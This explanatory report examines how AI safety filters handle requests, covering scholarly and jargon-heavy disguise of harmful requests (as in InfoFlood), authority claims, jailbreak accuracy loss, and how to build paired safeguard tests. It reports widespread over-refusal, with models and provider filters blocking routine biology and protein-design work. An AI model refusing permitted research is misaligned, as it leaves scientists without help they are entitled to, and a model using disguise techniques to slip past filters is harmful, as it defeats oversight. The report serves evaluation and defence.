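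Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refused requests because their meaning was close to harmful content, rather than reacting only to keywords. That may be right, but the low keyword score is weak evidence for it. The published percentages imply that only about 5% of the requests contained an offensive term and about 6% stated authorisation. A predictor that uses only those features cannot distinguish among the remaining requests, roughly nine in ten. Its score can be poor even if the terms strongly affect how models respond to the few requests that contain them, as the gap between 30.5% and 11.2% suggests.

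Embeddings carry information about vocabulary and style as well as meaning. A high score therefore shows that the text of a request is a good predictor of whether a model will refuse it, but not whether meaning or wording is responsible. Either way, the refusals can't have reflected a difference between good and bad purposes, because all the students had good ones.

### Deference to authority

The students who stated their authorisation did not get more help, as they should have if models simply deferred to authority. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make them. When they rewrote requests to remove the authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they describe rewriting only requests that a model had already refused, so the rate could not rise, and models might have answered some of these requests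 on a second try without any rewriting.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* avoids that problem by sending the same harmless requests with and without a legal role. Three of the four small models it tested refused more often when the user claimed a legal role. On average, claiming to work for a supreme court also raised refusals more than claiming to be a defence lawyer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the models deferred to authority.

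Claiming a professional role could greatly increase refusals. The researchers asked the models to extract information from paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs when the user stated no role, and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost none in either case, so a court using either of those models for this job might never notice the problem.

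There is also evidence that models defer to authority. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that three models from 2025 complied with 35% of requests that included a cue of authority, compared with 25% of similar requests without one. They suggest that models learn this habit from human writing, in which people often defer to experts. However, the cue was part of an imagined scene, not a citation or a user's claim about their own job.

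The effect of citations is harder to classify. Khurana and colleagues found that citations increased factual errors most when a true claim came with an invented citation. Deference doesn't explain this increase, because the models' error was to deny the claim, and a deferential model would have accepted it. For false claims, citations reduced errors in Llama, Claude and GPT models and increased them in Gemma models and Phi-4.

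Signs of authority clearly affect what models do, but not in a consistent direction. One possible reason is that a user's claim about their job resembles a familiar trick, while a citation in an academic paragraph looks normal. Nobody seems to have compared the two on the same requests. Until someone does, a tester shouldn't assume that a safeguard that ignores false credentials will also ignore false citations.

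### When the purpose is not in the text

A safeguard cannot distinguish a pharmacology student from a would-be poisoner who sends the same question about snake venom unless it has other information, such as the rest of the conversation or a verified identity.

The logic is hard to dispute, but nobody knows how many real requests are like this. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* that filters caught most conspicuous attacks but passed many harmful requests that resembled ordinary questions. They warn that this association doesn't prove the resemblance caused the failures, since the attacks also differed in other ways.

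Xu and colleagues also surveyed 95 people about seven ambiguous requests. In one, someone who suspected another person of manipulating them asked about common gaslighting tactics. Of the respondents, 49.5% leaned towards answering, 12.6% leaned towards refusing, and the rest were neutral or unsure. On a question about how hackers had broken into a website in the news, 23.2% favoured an answer, 34.7% favoured a refusal and 42.1% were neutral or unsure. Respondents agreed more about a question on a homemade bomb, which 66.3% would refuse.

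A developer therefore can't settle every ambiguous case by asking what a reasonable person would want. But the survey respondents judged what a model should do, not what the sender intended. Two people could agree that a question about gaslighting is almost certainly innocent and still disagree about whether a model should answer it. Researchers could better test whether readers can infer a sender's purpose by showing experts real requests from senders whose aims are already known and counting how often the experts guess correctly.

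Some purposes are easier to infer than others. Several models refused Liu and colleagues' biology task every time, even though its wording concealed the aim, perhaps because the work itself revealed it. Stating a purpose openly doesn't always make much difference. In Meguimtsop and Acuna's tests, adding the user's personal motive to improper requests raised refusals only a little, which suggests that missing information isn't the whole problem.

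The purpose of a request also doesn't always matter. Some answers are safe to give anyone, and a few are too dangerous to give a stranger whatever the reason. Purpose matters most for the requests in between, which include much ordinary work in biology and computer security.

### How technical language can both pass and trigger safeguards

Technical language seems to make refusals less likely in some cases and more likely in others. In *InfoFlood*, dense academic prose helped harmful requests get past the models, yet words such as "exploit" were associated with more refusals of students' harmless requests. In biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that systems that refused more of the concealed hazards also refused more of the routine research. The researchers attribute this correlation of 0.91 to surface text.

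The term "technical language" causes some of the confusion because it covers both academic style, which uses long noun phrases and leaves out the people involved, and the vocabulary of a particular hazard, such as the names of toxins or pathogens. A request can have either without the other. "What does this toxin do?" is plain English with a hazard word, while the food scientist's question about retrogradation is academic but mentions no hazard.

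A general filter may have learned to recognize harm mainly from blunt, casual requests, so a harmful request in academic style would not resemble the ones it learned to stop. A specialist filter for biology or cybersecurity may have learned mainly from examples full of hazard words, so it would react to those words no matter who used them. The same jargon-heavy request could therefore pass the general filter and trigger the specialist one.

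This is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested it. Some of the evidence fits only loosely, because the models that refused the students were general-purpose. To include them, "specialist" would have to mean any safeguard whose training covered a field's hazard words, even if it also does other things.

Unfamiliar style can also lead safeguards to block harmless text. When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote answers in legalese, mock Shakespeare and other odd styles, the 8-billion-parameter guard model Granite Guardian changed its verdict on 18.9% of the answers it had confidently rated safe, compared with 0.06% after ordinary rewording. A general filter may therefore block harmless academic writing as well as miss harmful requests written in academic style.

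*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating the effect of hazard vocabulary. It contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same but the target changes, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous organism or a toxin. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Of the refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which suggests a standard filter rather than case-by-case judgement by the model. But the real danger changes along with the target's name, so a filter that responds to words and one that responds to the actual hazard could produce the same results.

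A direct test would vary style and hazard words separately. Testers would write each request in four versions, using either plain or academic style and either the hazard words or ordinary descriptions of the same things. They would include both harmful and legitimate requests, and run every version through a general filter and a specialist filter without the main model, so that its refusals didn't hide the result.

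If the inference is right, academic style should make the general filter miss more harmful requests, whether or not the hazard words are present. Hazard words should make the specialist filter wrongly block more legitimate requests in both styles. The inference is wrong if either style or hazard words affect the two filters equally. Testing for wrongful blocks requires only legitimate requests, so a team could start there without handling harmful material.

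Even a clear result wouldn't show that training data was the cause. To test that, researchers would need a general filter they could retrain. They could add harmful examples in academic style to one copy's training data and the same number of plain ones to another's, then compare how many disguised requests each copy missed. If both improved equally, the filter had needed more examples of harm rather than a wider range of writing styles.

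## Building a paired test of a safeguard

In a paired test, a safeguard receives harmful and legitimate requests, each in a plain and a scholarly version. The results show whether the wording changes how many harmful requests it misses and how many legitimate ones it blocks. Most of the work is preparation, and mistakes made then are hard to correct later.

### Writing down the policy

Testers should begin by writing down what the safeguard is supposed to stop, which many researchers don't do. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed one or left the decision to whatever program judged the answers.

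The choice of judging program can then decide the result. Wan and colleagues applied eight judging methods from those papers to the same 1,040 answers from two old models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One method rated Llama 2 as weaker and another rated Llama 3 as weaker, while a human reader found little difference between the models. One answer, supposedly fake news, was an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two methods flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

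A usable policy specifies which subjects it covers, how much detail is unacceptable, and whether partial help or a failed attempt counts. Wan and colleagues varied their rule with the stakes. For weapons or hacking, they counted any answer that supplied the steps, even if the steps wouldn't work, but they counted a fake news story only if it could cause harm. Another team could reasonably choose a different rule, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

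Some requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly legitimate under the policy. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* labels requests benign, malicious, or dual-use, and reserves the last label for requests whose intent is unclear. Testers should put unclear requests in a separate group and report its results separately. If they force these requests into the harmful or legitimate group, the error rates will partly measure their own guesses.

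### Collecting the requests

Legitimate requests should come from people who work in the field. A toxicologist, for example, can supply questions from the past month, including the dull ones, with the abbreviations and half-finished sentences that an outsider would clean up. A second expert from the same field should confirm that a colleague could plausibly send each request and that the policy allows an answer.

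Harmful requests should come from existing benchmarks with controlled access, so that the team doesn't create new hazardous material. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, took 50 requests from each of two established sets after removing near-duplicates, which make a test look bigger than it is. The team still needs to check established requests against the written policy, since some, like most of the political ones that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, may not clearly break it.

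The harmful and legitimate requests should also cover the same topics. Otherwise, a filter that blocks every mention of a toxin could score perfectly on a test that pairs harmful questions about toxins with legitimate ones about gardening. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), each harmful request has a benign partner with similar keywords. The pairs in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) keep the same event or institution and change what the user wants, for example from an explanation to persuasive text. BioSecBench-Refusal applies the same idea to biology.

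### Filling the four cells

Each request then needs a plain and a scholarly version, which gives four groups, or cells. As a harmless example, suppose the kitchen assistant must decline questions about bread but should answer questions about cake.

| | Plain | Scholarly |
|---|---|---|
| Should be declined | Why does my bread go stale in the fridge? | What mechanisms account for the staling of wheat bread under refrigerated storage? |
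| Should be answered | Why did my sponge cake sink in the middle? | What mechanisms account for the central collapse of sponge cake after baking? |

A team can rehearse the whole test on a policy like this before handling anything dangerous. For the real test, a small authorised group should prepare the scholarly versions of harmful requests or take them from a controlled benchmark.

Rewriting can easily bias the comparison. Experts' requests usually start out scholarly and benchmark requests usually start out plain, so the rewritten version would be the plain one for experts' requests and the scholarly one for benchmark requests. A filter might then react to signs of rewriting. To reduce this problem, the same people should edit all four cells, and the two versions of each request should be similar in length.

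Rewriting can also change what a request means. *D-Judge* (2026) checked reworded answers with a model that estimates whether one text implies another, and kept only pairs in which each text implied the other. The same check works on requests. It would reject a scholarly version of the bread question that named starch, because the plain version does not mention it. An automatic check may miss a distinction that matters to a chemist, so an expert should read the pairs too.

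In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) reworded school maths problems to include alarming subjects, then reworded them again with unicorns and magic potions. They kept a problem only if the model could solve the unicorn version, which suggested that the rewording hadn't spoiled the maths. Testers could run a similar check by rewriting legitimate questions with known answers in the same style as the harmful requests and seeing whether an unguarded model still gets them right.

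### Holding out styles and fields

The team repairing the safeguard will need some of the requests to work with, and others must stay hidden for the final test. Splitting the requests at random isn't enough, because if both sets contain questions written like journal abstracts, a filter can learn to recognise journal abstracts and pass the final test without handling any other academic style better.

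Testers should hold back at least one whole style, such as grant proposals, and at least one whole field, such as toxicology, for testing. They should hold back the legitimate requests along with the harmful ones, and keep the plain and scholarly versions of each request on the same side of the split. The reason, according to Kaur (2026) in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is that a pass should be evidence of a general safety property, but a model may simply have "learned to pass".

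### Restricting access to the harmful set

A tested set of harmful requests that get past a safeguard is dangerous, and the answers may be more so. Only named people should have access to either, and neither should be stored in an ordinary bug tracker. Teams can usually share results as totals. *SomaliBench Eval* reports aggregate figures and prints no harmful requests or answers. In *FUSE*, a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep dual-use requests and answers under controlled access and share the rest of their materials more openly.

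A team testing another company's model should get permission first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) left out commercial models partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended, which would have interrupted the experiments.

### A worked example

Suppose a team tests a filter that blocks a request or lets it through, with 200 requests in each cell. The figures are invented.

| | Plain | Scholarly | Scholarly, after a "repair" |
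|---|---|---|---|
| Missed requests, out of 200 harmful | 8 (4%) | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Wrongful blocks, out of 200 legitimate | 4 (2%) | 50 (25%) | 90 (45%) |
| Detection rate minus wrongful-block rate | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The filter works well on plain requests, but on scholarly ones it misses many more harmful requests and also blocks many more experts. The academic wording has made it worse at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. If the wording had only made the filter more lenient, it would have missed more harmful requests but blocked fewer experts.

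After the team changes the filter, the share of harmful requests in scholarly language that it misses falls from 30% to 10%, but the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks rises from 25% to 45%. A test with no harmless requests would show only the improvement.

A simple way to check whether the filter has improved is to subtract the wrongful-block rate from the detection rate, which is the share of harmful requests the filter stops:

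J = detection rate − wrongful-block rate

Statisticians call this Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that blocks harmful and legitimate requests equally often. J was 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 before the repair and 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45 after it. The new filter blocks 40 more harmful requests and 40 more legitimate ones, so the repair only moved the threshold, the point at which the filter blocks a request. If the new filter had missed only 10% of harmful requests and blocked only 10% of legitimate ones, J would have risen to 0.80.

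J isn't a perfect guide, because it can change somewhat when only the threshold moves. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use a pair of measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people detect something from how ready they are to report it. If H is the share of harmful requests stopped and F is the share of legitimate requests stopped, then

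d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 25% becomes −0.67. A higher d′ means the safeguard separates the two groups better, and a lower c means it blocks more readily.

In the example, d′ rises from 1.20 to 1.41. With only 200 requests per cell, that is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The fall in c, from 0.08 to −0.58, is far too large for chance. The second method therefore leads to much the same conclusion as the first, that the filter clearly became stricter but may not have become any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

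Real safeguards behave this way too. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models different standing instructions and sent them safe and unsafe requests. Every model was more inclined to refuse when the instructions emphasised refusing than when they emphasised answering, but the effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent. Clearer instructions also made the models refuse more without reliably helping them tell safe requests from unsafe ones. They tested the three leading commercial models on only about 30 requests each, so most of the evidence comes from the ten open models. Still, a team that tries to counter scholarly disguise by adding a stern instruction should expect results similar to those in the last column of the table.

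The pairing also lets researchers compare each request with itself, which shows the effect of wording most directly. Suppose the original filter missed 5 of the harmful requests in both versions, 55 only in the scholarly version and 3 only in the plain version. The effect of wording can then be expressed as the ratio of 55 to 3. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of ratio alongside d′ because the ratio doesn't depend on bell curves. When one version of a request has no usable verdict, the researchers leave out the other version too.

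### What zero misses can show

Suppose a better repair brings missed scholarly requests down to 0 out of 200. By the usual 95% standard, the test still can't rule out a true miss rate of about 1.5%. A filter with that rate would have a chance of 0.985^200, or about 5%, of catching all 200 requests.

Medical researchers use the rule of three for this. If no one in a trial of n people has a side effect, the upper limit for its true rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for trials of more than 30 people and advises them to check how carefully the researchers looked for the side effect. The judge in a safeguard test can also miss harmful answers. If it notices only half of them, the upper limit for 0 out of 200 doubles to about 3%.

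The limits are much wider for individual fields. If the 200 requests cover ten fields equally, each field has 20, and finding no misses in one field is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%. To lower a field's limit to 0.1%, a team would need about 3,000 requests in that field with no misses.

Kaur argues that tests of practical size are good enough for common failures but nearly useless for very rare ones. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, 299 requests are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. But a run of 520 requests with no harmful answers hardly helps to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because that result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

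All these calculations assume that the test requests are independent and resemble those the safeguard will receive in use. Twenty rewordings of one request provide much less information than twenty different requests. People who want harmful help will keep looking for wording that works, so an upper limit of 1.5% may not hold for someone who tries a style the test left out.

### Judging the answers

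If the test covers only an input classifier, the testers just need to know which requests it blocked. If a model also answers the requests, someone has to judge the answers, and a single label of "harmful" combines several questions: whether the model refused, whether the answer is correct, whether it is specific enough to act on, and whether it helps the person more than the sources they already had.

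The kitchen assistant's responses can vary separately in willingness, accuracy, specificity and how much they add to what a search would find. It might apologise, say that it can't discuss bread, and then explain staling in full. It might answer willingly but wrongly blame the flour's expiry date. It might say that storage conditions matter, which is correct but too vague to use. Or it might give a precise and accurate explanation that also appears on the first page of search results.

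Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and measured the frequency and severity of harmful answers separately. When models that resisted pressure well did comply, their answers were no less usable than other models'. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't mean that the few harmful answers are mild.

Correctness also needs its own judge. The judge prompt in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to ignore safety and policy, and it distinguishes claims about the world from instructions that someone might follow. To measure specificity, *ROK-FORTRESS* gives each request one to seven yes-or-no questions written for it. A grader can answer a question like "Does it give a temperature?" more consistently than "How harmful is this?"

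Added help is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what the person could have done without the model. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers recruited 46 technical and 32 operational experts, and each attack plan was graded separately four to six times. Few teams could grade every answer this way, but they could do so for answers already found to be correct and specific.

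### Checking the judge

Jin and colleagues compared their judge model's ratings with those of three experts, who agreed closely with one another. The judge ranked the models in a broadly similar order, but on a 100-point scale it rated their defences 23.8 points stronger and their answers 18.4 points more harmful than the experts did. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

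*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a more pessimistic result. It compared the verdicts of several widely used judge models with 6,642 human labels, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on which model's answers they were judging. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and up to 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model.

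That result probably makes judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The labels also recorded whether the model tried to comply, so an answer full of errors could count as harmful. But the difficult answers matter most in a test of scholarly disguise, and the study gives good reason to distrust a judge that nobody has checked on them. Agreement between judges is no substitute for that check, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

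Experts should therefore label a random sample of answers from every cell, including answers that the judge called harmless. From the sample, the team can estimate t and f, the rates at which the judge rightly and wrongly labels answers harmful, and run the earlier formula for the expected rate backwards. If the judge labels a share m of all the answers harmful, the corrected rate is

α = (m − f) ÷ (t − f)

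Suppose the judge labels 30% of the answers to scholarly requests harmful, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15), or 20%. On plain requests, the same judge might wrongly flag only 2% of the harmless answers, so a measured rate of 4% would become about 2%. The measured gap of 26 points between the two styles would shrink to about 18.

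Readers of the results need to know who the experts were, because a microbiologist can't necessarily tell whether an answer about computer security would work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state graders' qualifications and institutional ties and, for full credit, how many graders there were and how the developers recruited them.

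### Whether jailbreaks make answers worse

A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. If jailbreaks degraded the answers enough, the number of harmful requests a safeguard misses would overstate the risk.

Researchers can't easily mark instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions and then applied eight known jailbreaks. They defined the "jailbreak tax" as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

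jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

If a model's score falls from 90% to 72%, the tax is 20%. On maths problems, the tax reached 92% for one method and was close to zero for others, even when the methods got answers about equally often.

The loss of accuracy that jailbreaks cause has shrunk as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, mostly with biology questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions of fact.

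Nineteen of the 28 methods used ciphers, which a weaker model may fail to decode. Among the other nine, the study's representative examples reduced performance by less than 10% for every model stronger than Haiku. Academic wording also needs no decoding, so it probably has little effect on a capable model's performance, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test that directly. The questions were also multiple choice, which is easier than writing a working procedure. In a preliminary test on a longer task using software tools, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 fell by 40% on average. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making answers worse, and people building a paired test shouldn't assume it either.

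### Whether someone who can write the jargon needs the help

A sceptic might say that anyone able to disguise a request as scholarship doesn't need to. Someone who can write a convincing research question in virology presumably knows virology already and could find the answer in a journal.

This argument is weak because people don't have to write the disguise themselves. A language model can write it for them, and the method in *InfoFlood* was automated, so scholarly wording is no longer good evidence that the sender is a scholar. A real expert in one field may also need help in another, and a chemist could easily sound credible to a biology filter.

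The sceptic has a stronger case about what happens after the model answers. A beginner who gets a technical answer still has to understand it, notice its mistakes and carry it out. Two studies from 2026 measured how much models help beginners in biology, and their results at first seem to disagree. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave participants tasks on a computer, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had participants work in a laboratory.

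| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 without a science background, 47 with one | 153, mostly undergraduates |
| Work | Biology questions and coding tasks, up to 13 hours each | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Completing three core tasks |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | Over 17% | 5.2% |

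Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. In one task the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the novices with models did no better than those without. This might mean that much of the benefit came from finding the right material, but some participants had incomplete instructions for that task and some models refused to help.

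In the study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards. Many of the questions were ordinary biology that a safeguard should allow, so this is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds.

In the laboratory trial, only 4 of the 77 people with models and 5 of the 76 without them completed the core tasks, which are steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

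The two results are compatible because a model can help a beginner answer a question about cell culture without teaching them to keep the cells free of contamination. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any model. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know which follow-up questions to ask or when an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the beginners using them, which is consistent with this.

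Neither study tested scholarly disguise. The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, so it measured what people can do once they have a model's help. Its result supports part of the sceptic's case, because getting an answer was not enough for most beginners. But the models in both studies date from 2025, and those in the laboratory trial often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A newer model that made fewer of these mistakes could help the same beginners much more.

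## Measuring how often real experts are blocked

The best evidence of how often safeguards block legitimate experts comes from biology, where two groups built tests from realistic research tasks in 2026. The strictest systems refused most of the legitimate work, far more than the 12% of requests that models refused in the student cyber-defence contest.

### Routine research and concealed hazards

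In July 2026 Wintermute and colleagues published BioSecBench-Refusal, a set of 107 tasks by 14 specialists. Sixty-one are routine and follow analyses in published papers. One of these asks for peptides (short protein chains) that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. The other 46 tasks are fictional requests that look like research but conceal a biological hazard. Most tasks come with data files, and the models work as agents, opening the files and running software over many steps.

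The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They ran six of the models in two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools), which made 16 configurations in all. Each configuration attempted every task three times.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazards, and the gap widened as the work required stricter laboratory containment, up to the third of the four standard levels. There were too few tasks at the fourth level to tell whether the gap kept widening.

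If every refusal of a routine task counts as a wrongful block, most of these systems have a Youden's J below zero, which is worse than blocking requests at random. This result depends heavily on how the specialists wrote the tasks. The routine ones are full of words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous ones avoid obvious warning words, so a filter that reacts to vocabulary will do badly. The test is therefore good evidence that the filters react to vocabulary, but the 74% doesn't measure what share of an ordinary biologist's work a safeguard would block.

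Wintermute and colleagues also attribute the correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates to surface text, but it is weaker evidence than the gap. Half of the configurations run Anthropic's models, so the 16 points are far from independent. A cautious system would also refuse more of everything, even if it judged each task on its merits.

The biggest limit for studying scholarly disguise is that the hazards are in the data files, not the jargon. A safeguard that reliably recognised harmful requests in academic prose could still miss these hazards if it never analysed the files. The routine and hazardous tasks also aren't matched pairs, so they may differ in subject and difficulty as well as danger.

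The refusal rates also have some smaller problems. About 10% of the runs produced no usable result, and the researchers counted those as not blocked, which may make the rates a little too low. On the other hand, a provider might defend some of the refusals, since Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that the routine tasks are perfectly safe. The tests ran on the platform of LatchBio, a research software company that employs some of the authors and would benefit if models refused biologists less often. Outsiders can't easily check the tasks, because only two are public, for safety reasons.

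### Which layer refused

In most configurations, provider blocks were much more common than model refusals. OpenAI's filter stopped GPT-5.5 from answering 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. A developer who saw only the 44% total might spend months retraining the model, even though the filter accounted for nearly all of that total.

The 4% slightly understates how often the model itself declines tasks, because it counts tasks that the filter blocked and the model had no chance to decline. Of the 60 tasks that the filter didn't block, the model declined 4, or about 7%. A developer would have to run the blocked tasks with the filter turned off to find out how the model would have handled them.

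Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether a task raised a biosecurity concern, instead of asking them to do it. They report that GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards this way, up from 13%, and they see promise in letting models reason about the biology. But in one harness, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. The model refused five times as many routine tasks as before, while the share of hazards caught rose by at most 7 points. The researchers call the estimates preliminary because the filters left few runs to study, but on these figures the model mostly became more likely to refuse tasks in general.

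### Why a refusal rate ranks models wrongly

RefusalBench, which Weidener and colleagues ran in May 2026, has the matched requests that BioSecBench-Refusal lacks. Each of its 47 sets has a benign, a borderline and a dual-use protein-design request. The benign target is an ordinary human protein. The borderline target comes from an organism that needs high containment or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. The dual-use target is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. The researchers sent all 141 requests to 19 models, five times each.

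On average, the models refused 20% of benign requests, 34% of borderline ones and 42% of dual-use ones. Three models refused more than half of the benign requests, while most of the others refused fewer than 7%.

Weidener and colleagues argue that ranking models by how often they refuse leads to wrong conclusions about safety. Their figures for seven of the models show why. The first J counts refusing a dual-use request as correct. The second uses 15 separate requests that the researchers designed to be clearly harmful. Both count refusing a benign request as a mistake.

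| Model | All refusals | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
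| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 has a J close to zero because it refused almost everything, including work on ordinary human proteins, yet it would rank as the safest of the 19 models by refusal rate. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the highest J on either measure.

The first J is flawed because it penalizes models for helping with dual-use requests, which keep a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of a treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when the comparison uses the clearly harmful requests instead. Whether Gemini's responses are too permissive or appropriate depends on whether models should refuse dual-use research, which statistics can't settle. The main argument holds under both measures because Kimi does badly on each, but 15 harmful requests are a small sample.

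The benchmark also includes three successive versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 77% of benign requests, up from 33%. The earlier versions already refused every dual-use request, so version 4.7 couldn't refuse more of those. Weidener and colleagues call the change a step backwards. The higher refusal rate clearly hinders researchers, but RefusalBench contains no disguised requests, so it can't show whether the stricter safeguard caught more of them.

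Refusals varied just as widely by subfield. Anthropic's four models refused 10% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of benign requests to design an enzyme, although every target was an ordinary human protein. GPT-5.5 had a different pattern, refusing 97% of requests to write analysis scripts and 57% of those about structure across all three risk levels. A single refusal rate for "biology" would therefore be of very little use to an enzyme designer choosing a model.

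RefusalBench covers only protein design. The researchers built its requests from public databases using a set pattern, so the requests may not resemble what scientists type at work. No panel of experts decided which borderline refusals were justified. All five authors work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence.

### When a weaker model answers instead

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic called this switch far better than an outright refusal, which is fair, but the blocked subjects were very broad. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for developers, lists "lab methods or molecular mechanisms" among them, which covers much of what a laboratory biologist would want to ask.

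According to the launch announcement, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic published that figure on release day, so it can't describe normal public use. It also averages over all users, including the many who never ask about biology. Suppose 2,000 out of 100,000 sessions belong to biologists and the classifiers flag every one of them. Those sessions would add only two percentage points to the overall rate, so it could stay under 5% even if the model never answered a biologist.

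One early complaint came from Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who filed a bug report about model switches in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes the report and says that the switch can happen on a user's first turn. The headline is misleading because the 5% covers all flagged sessions, not just greetings. The classifiers may flag a greeting because they also check files, such as disease models in the folder the user is working in.

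OpenAI has drawn similar complaints to Anthropic. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher describes blanket refusals of ordinary academic biomedical work. The writer adds that verified access could favour scientists at major research centres over those in countries such as Brazil. These accounts are credible examples of what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does, because people whose questions were answered have no reason to post.

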